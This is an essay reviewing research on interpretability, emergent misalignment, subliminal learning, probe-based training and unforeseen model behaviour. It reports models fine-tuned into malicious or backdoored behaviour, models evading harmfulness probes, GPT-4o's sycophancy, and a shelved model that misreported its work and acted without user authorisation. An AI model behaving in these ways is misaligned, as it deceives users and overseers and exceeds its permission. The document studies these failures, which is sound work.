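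The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the text as Gemma wrote, which led it to make fewer false claims in the text that followed. Another 13 came from the errors that the retractions and corrections resolved directly, and the remaining 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model made about 31 per cent fewer false claims without retraining, so most of the benefit came from how the builders used the model and not from retraining it.

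As rewards, the probes compared favourably with asking Gemma to judge its own claims in words, which doesn't use its internals. Each probe judgement also cost about a ninetieth as much as one from the stronger model. But the probes imitated that model's judgements, so they reduced the cost of good supervision without improving its quality.

### When the data cannot settle the matter

The best evidence that internal methods can do what others can't comes from cases like Marks's biographies. Suppose every training photo of a water bird has water behind it, and every land bird has land. Let $x_1$ describe the bird and $x_2$ the background, each 1 for water and −1 for land, and let the network's score for "water bird" be

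$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

In the training photos $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. A network with weights of 2 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0 and 2, but the first gives a water bird on land a score of 2 and the second gives it −2. Adding a penalty on $w_2^2$ gives the first network the lower loss.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply such a penalty to real networks. They measure how much the output responds to changes in an unwanted concept inside the network, and add the square of that response to the loss. The network may still represent the concept, but relying on it increases the loss. On a standard set of bird photos with this flaw, the network's accuracy on the hardest group, such as water birds on land, reached the ceiling. On chest X-rays with a similar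 flaw, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the misleading concepts automatically.

Their most relevant test for language models concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. They used preference data in which the sycophancy came from the pattern of the whole collection rather than from obvious examples that could be removed. Methods that changed only the data or the loss failed. With the same data, the internal penalty reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities. This is the clearest recent case in which an internal method beat methods that ignore the internals. It also comes close to passing the fourth test of whether opacity is declining, which is to change one property without side effects, at least for the abilities the team measured.

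The papers by Fel, Bhalla, and Prasad and their colleagues share several authors and a connection to Goodfire, an interpretability company, so replication by other groups would be valuable. Builders also need a way to find the internal direction for an unwanted concept, and to do that they must first suspect or discover the concept.

Training on an internal measurement can also make that measurement unreliable. A network can lower a probe's harmfulness reading by giving safer answers, or by representing harmfulness in a way the probe no longer detects. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model against a fixed probe could reduce the loss to zero while the model still complied with harmful requests. New probes could still detect the harmfulness, and when the probes were repeatedly updated during training, the model became safer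 and more honest.

Fel and colleagues explain how a builder can close off part of this escape route. In reinforcement learning, the builder can use the probe's score only as a reward, which changes which answers the model tends to give. If the builder also lets the gradient pass through the score, training can alter the internal activity that produces the score, even when the answer stays the same. In their experiments on cheating at programming tasks, the second method stopped the cheating but badly damaged the original detector, though refitting restored it. For harmfulness, they took the readings from a frozen copy of the starting model. The resulting model was less harmful than an equally useful one trained with constantly updated probes.

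### Networks trained to be readable

Builders could instead design the network to be easier to understand. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for one neuron to mix unrelated tasks.

For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could perform the task while every other part was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same pretraining loss. One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another registers which kind, and attention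 copies the kind to the end of the text. When the researchers disabled only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed.

Another circuit tracks whether one list sits inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 8 tokens give an average of 0.25, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. That is less than the 0.125 from a single bracket in 8 tokens, so the network should treat a long nested list as a simple one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Reading one network thus led to a correct forecast of how others would behave, though not of what a training choice would do.

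Sparse training is a worse way to build capable models than ordinary training. Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they will probably never match the best systems. They also had trouble keeping the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their preliminary attempts to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one may be more useful. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

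### From a finished network back to its training

Suppose an investigator finds the exact features that make a chatbot flatter its users. She can suppress the flattery, but she still doesn't know whether it came from the pretraining text, the examples of good answers or the reward, so she can't tell the builders what to change next time. Fel and colleagues similarly reduced sycophancy with a penalty that works without identifying which examples taught the model to be sycophantic.

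Even the modular addition network leaves such a gap. Because 113 is prime, no frequency has an advantage over any other, so the algorithm doesn't explain why training settled on frequency 14 rather than 15. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the hyperparameters led networks to learn qualitatively different methods for the same task. Transformers used a handful of frequencies, whereas simpler networks without attention used as many as possible. Someone who had studied only one finished network could not have known that the choice of hyperparameters and architecture mattered.

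Studying networks during training narrows down the possible causes of what they learn. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2021 study of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. The study found that AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and rediscovered human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. A builder who knows that a concept appeared by step 30,000 can rule out anything that changed later. To find out which earlier choice produced it, she has to alter one and train again, as Nanda and colleagues did with weight decay. Retraining is easy for a one-layer network but very expensive for a large language model.

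Other methods look for the training examples responsible for a model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, covers two kinds. Some search the training data for passages that match the model's output word for word. Others use gradients to estimate how a particular example would change the weights and therefore the output. Either can give a builder a list of candidate examples, but only retraining without those examples would show directly whether the behaviour depended on them.

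Mathematics can sometimes explain why training produces the solutions that interpretability researchers find. After they found that networks add by combining waves, theorists proved that a solution of this kind maximises the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest rival. Other theorists linked a tendency towards wide margins to grokking in similar networks. Simon and colleagues hope for many more such exchanges, in which interpretability researchers discover what a network has learned and theorists work out why.

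## Behaviour that developers did not foresee

Most of the methods above for removing an unwanted trait work only if someone already suspects the trait. Builders would rather know beforehand which traits a change in training will produce. They can't learn this from forecasts of the loss, because two models with the same loss can behave very differently toward users. Several surprises from 2025 and 2026 show how little builders could predict about a model's behaviour before they trained it.

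### Insecure code and malicious answers

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. *Nature* published the work in January 2026, and Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the main results. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80 per cent of the time, which the original rarely did. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it also gave misaligned answers, such as malicious or violent advice, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

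Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and found it in other models too, including one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become malicious, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Another model was trained on equally insecure answers, but to users who had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and it did not become broadly misaligned either. The flaws alone therefore could not explain the effect, which depended on the model giving bad code to someone who had not asked for it. A third version wrote insecure code and gave malicious answers only when a trigger phrase appeared, so tests without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

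Researchers do not seem to have expected this. According to Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), AI safety experts failed to predict the result in a survey registered in advance. That report is second-hand, but it fits what other specialists have written. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that the misalignment was surprisingly broad. A builder could easily have predicted that the model would write more insecure code, but would not have predicted the broader misalignment.

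### How OpenAI traced the cause

Four months after the first report, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that training on data other than code could also cause the effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

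To find the cause, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activity to see which features made the model misbehave. One of the ten with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The feature's activity rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one.

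Their explanation is that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, because its training text contains them. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and those characters behave badly in other ways too. A toy calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that it is playing a villain rather than a helper, and that a villain gives insecure code half the time but a helper only 1 per cent of the time. If the model updated these odds by the rules of probability, then after $k$ insecure answers they would be

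$$\frac{\text{villain}}{\text{helper}} = \frac{1}{999} \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.01}\right)^{k}$$

After two answers the villain is favoured by 2.5 to 1, and after three by 125 to 1. When the user asks for insecure code for a class, a helper is as likely to give it as a villain is, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change, as in the control by Betley and colleagues. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow this formula and takes far more examples, but the calculation shows why the same code can have such different effects.

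Two other findings support the explanation. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, it also became misaligned, even though a reward is just a number, with no malicious text to copy. Some models trained this way also mentioned other characters, such as a "bad boy persona", in their written reasoning.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, the misaligned GPT-4o gave malicious answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5 per cent. But the model that Wang and colleagues corrected with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one they corrected with secure code, so the health advice had not fully undone the original training.

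Sparse autoencoders did better here than in the DeepMind team's test on harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues say the result made them more optimistic about the method. They also say their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, they could reproduce it with a few dozen prompts, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

The same study produced surprising results that the researchers could not explain. One of its starting models was a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained, for internal use, to answer every request. Nobody had known that this model sometimes recommended suicide to users who asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. Fine-tuning it on ordinary human-written answers raised its rate of misaligned responses to as much as three times the original 7 per cent.

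### Later tests of the explanation

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four models with public weights. Fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those connected with safety and being an assistant. By adjusting single features, they made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining, but showing it directly would require pretraining the model again without such stories.

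Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona by examining misaligned models, so it might describe only those models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) answers this objection by locating the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists. It also compares their effects with those of random directions, because changing a network's activity in almost any direction might do some damage.

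Researchers agree less about what fine-tuning does to the characters. Wang and colleagues describe it as moving the assistant towards a bad one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another change, in which the model loses its ability to keep characters distinct and stable. To tell the two changes apart, the paper proposes fine-tuning on harmful data while penalising any change in how the model answers questionnaires when it plays other characters. If the assistant still turned malicious, losing that ability would not be necessary for it to do so.

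Neither account explains why training doesn't teach the model only to write bad code. Intelligibberish summarises research which found that the broad solution reaches a lower loss than the narrow one and is more robust to disturbances. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule to look for exceptions, and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. A developer who wants to change only one property is therefore working against the way these networks learn, at least for this kind of data.

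### Traits passed on through numbers

Emergent misalignment starts from bad data, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and then have it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes expresses a fondness for cats as well, even answering questions with cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller Qwen model.

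They offered a theorem to explain it. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small gradient step to bring its output closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is proportional to the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

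$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta \,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher's step increased the teacher's preference for cats, a small enough step by the student will increase the student's preference too, or leave it about the same.

A network with two weights and output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ shows the effect. Suppose the question about animals is the input (1, 1) and the number task is (1, 0). Training raises both of the teacher's weights by 0.1, so its output rises by 0.2 for the animal question and by 0.1 for the number task. A student trained to copy the rise on the number task raises $w_1$ by 0.1. Its output for the animal question also rises by 0.1, although it was never trained on that question.

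The theorem requires teacher and student to share a starting point, and Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the two had different base models. Many developers now train on text that another model has written, as Qin and colleagues did with their rewritten web pages. If that model is closely related to the one being trained, reading the text for signs of an unwanted trait may not be enough.

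But the theorem covers only a single small step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. In the cat experiment, the teacher's trait came from an instruction rather than a change in its weights, so the theorem applies only by analogy. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is. LoRA saves computing resources in fine-tuning by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the effect depends on LoRA, the theorem omits something important, because it doesn't distinguish LoRA from other gradient training. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for its customers, so the paper concentrates on models with public weights, and the cause in GPT-4o is harder to determine.

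### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

These experiments all used training data that researchers had designed for them. In April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI got unwanted behaviour from a routine update to GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was behaving badly. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

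OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's more detailed follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

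Changes that pass their tests separately can fail together, even when their effects simply add up. Suppose the reward for an honest answer is 0.5 higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. Any one of them leaves honesty ahead by 0.3, but with all three, flattery leads by 0.1 and training starts to favour it.

The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers at the company were working on related problems. But no test before release measured sycophancy, so staff had no way to tell that this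 update would make the model sycophantic.

The explanation is plausible, because people often prefer to hear that they are right, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment. Neither account describes an experiment in which the company removed the new reward and trained the model again. The third test of declining opacity is whether developers can trace a failure to its cause. In this case, OpenAI identified a plausible cause but published no proof.

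### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a release. On 28 September 2026 it blocked one on such grounds, saying it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it did things that users had not authorised without first asking them.

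The version after GPT-6 Astra did not stay within its limits well enough to release, although GPT-6 Astra, announced a few weeks earlier, had seemed to succeed at this. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI afterwards built an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its limits when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's announcement of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI credited improvements ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

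A score of 0 per cent on one test was also a poor predictor of results on other tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, but a more persistent model may also be more willing to carry on without permission. This willingness is plausibly a side effect of the improvement, though the press reports do not identify which part of the training caused it. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

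OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, so OpenAI seems to have reduced the problem enough for a release but not eliminated it.

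### Explanation after the event and prediction before it

These cases can be read as progress. Researchers explained emergent misalignment within four months, well enough to switch it on and off with a single feature. Cloud and colleagues published a theorem along with their unexpected result. OpenAI discovered the sycophancy of 2025 only after release, but caught the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra before release. The number of published surprises is not by itself evidence against this reading, because researchers rarely write papers about the many training changes that did what they expected.

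On a less hopeful reading, every explanation came after the behaviour, and none helped anyone foresee the next surprise. The persona account did not lead anyone to predict subliminal learning, and OpenAI could not have used either finding to predict that GPT-6.1 Astra would misreport its work. Catching a fault before release helps users, but OpenAI had to train the model to find this one. It had planned an October launch, which suggests that it expected the model to pass.

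The second reading fits the opacity of construction better, because that opacity concerns what builders can say in advance. The first reading is right on a narrower point, that researchers can predict variations on a surprise once they have explained it.

A convincing prediction would name the training change, the resulting behaviour and how often it would occur before anyone trained the model. Suppose a team plans to fine-tune a chatbot on 6,000 false answers about gardening. It writes down that the chatbot will give malicious answers to between 10 and 25 per cent of a fixed list of questions, and to fewer than 1 per cent if users ask for the false answers as part of a quiz. It also names some behaviours that will not change. The forecast would have to beat a simple rule, such as "bad data makes bad models", which anyone could have applied after February 2025. The team would also need to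 succeed with several kinds of training change, including some that nobody had studied.

No published forecast of conduct seems to meet this standard, but some work meets part of it. Before fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to flag training data likely to shift a model's character. Zhang and colleagues found that they could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning by measuring its internal activity on the test questions beforehand. Such a predictor has to learn from models that have already gone wrong, and it identifies which questions will bring out bad answers, not whether a new kind of data will cause any. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the model's use on the company's own programming work. Such forecasts can help the company decide whether to release a finished model,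 but they come too late to help it choose how to train that model.

Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature can reveal misalignment earlier than ordinary tests. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad answers. Malicious answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad, but the feature had already risen at 5 per cent, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main test too, but was more deceptive on others.

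Wang and colleagues also checked whether the method could work without knowing which misbehaviour to look for. They ranked the features again, this time using only their activity on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. Someone who read the labels of those 100 features might have become suspicious without having heard of emergent misalignment. But the researchers had heard of it, and they don't know how to tell which features matter when there is no known misbehaviour to test them against. In a fair trial, people who didn't know what the model had learned would read such a list and write down how they expected the model to behave before anyone tested it.
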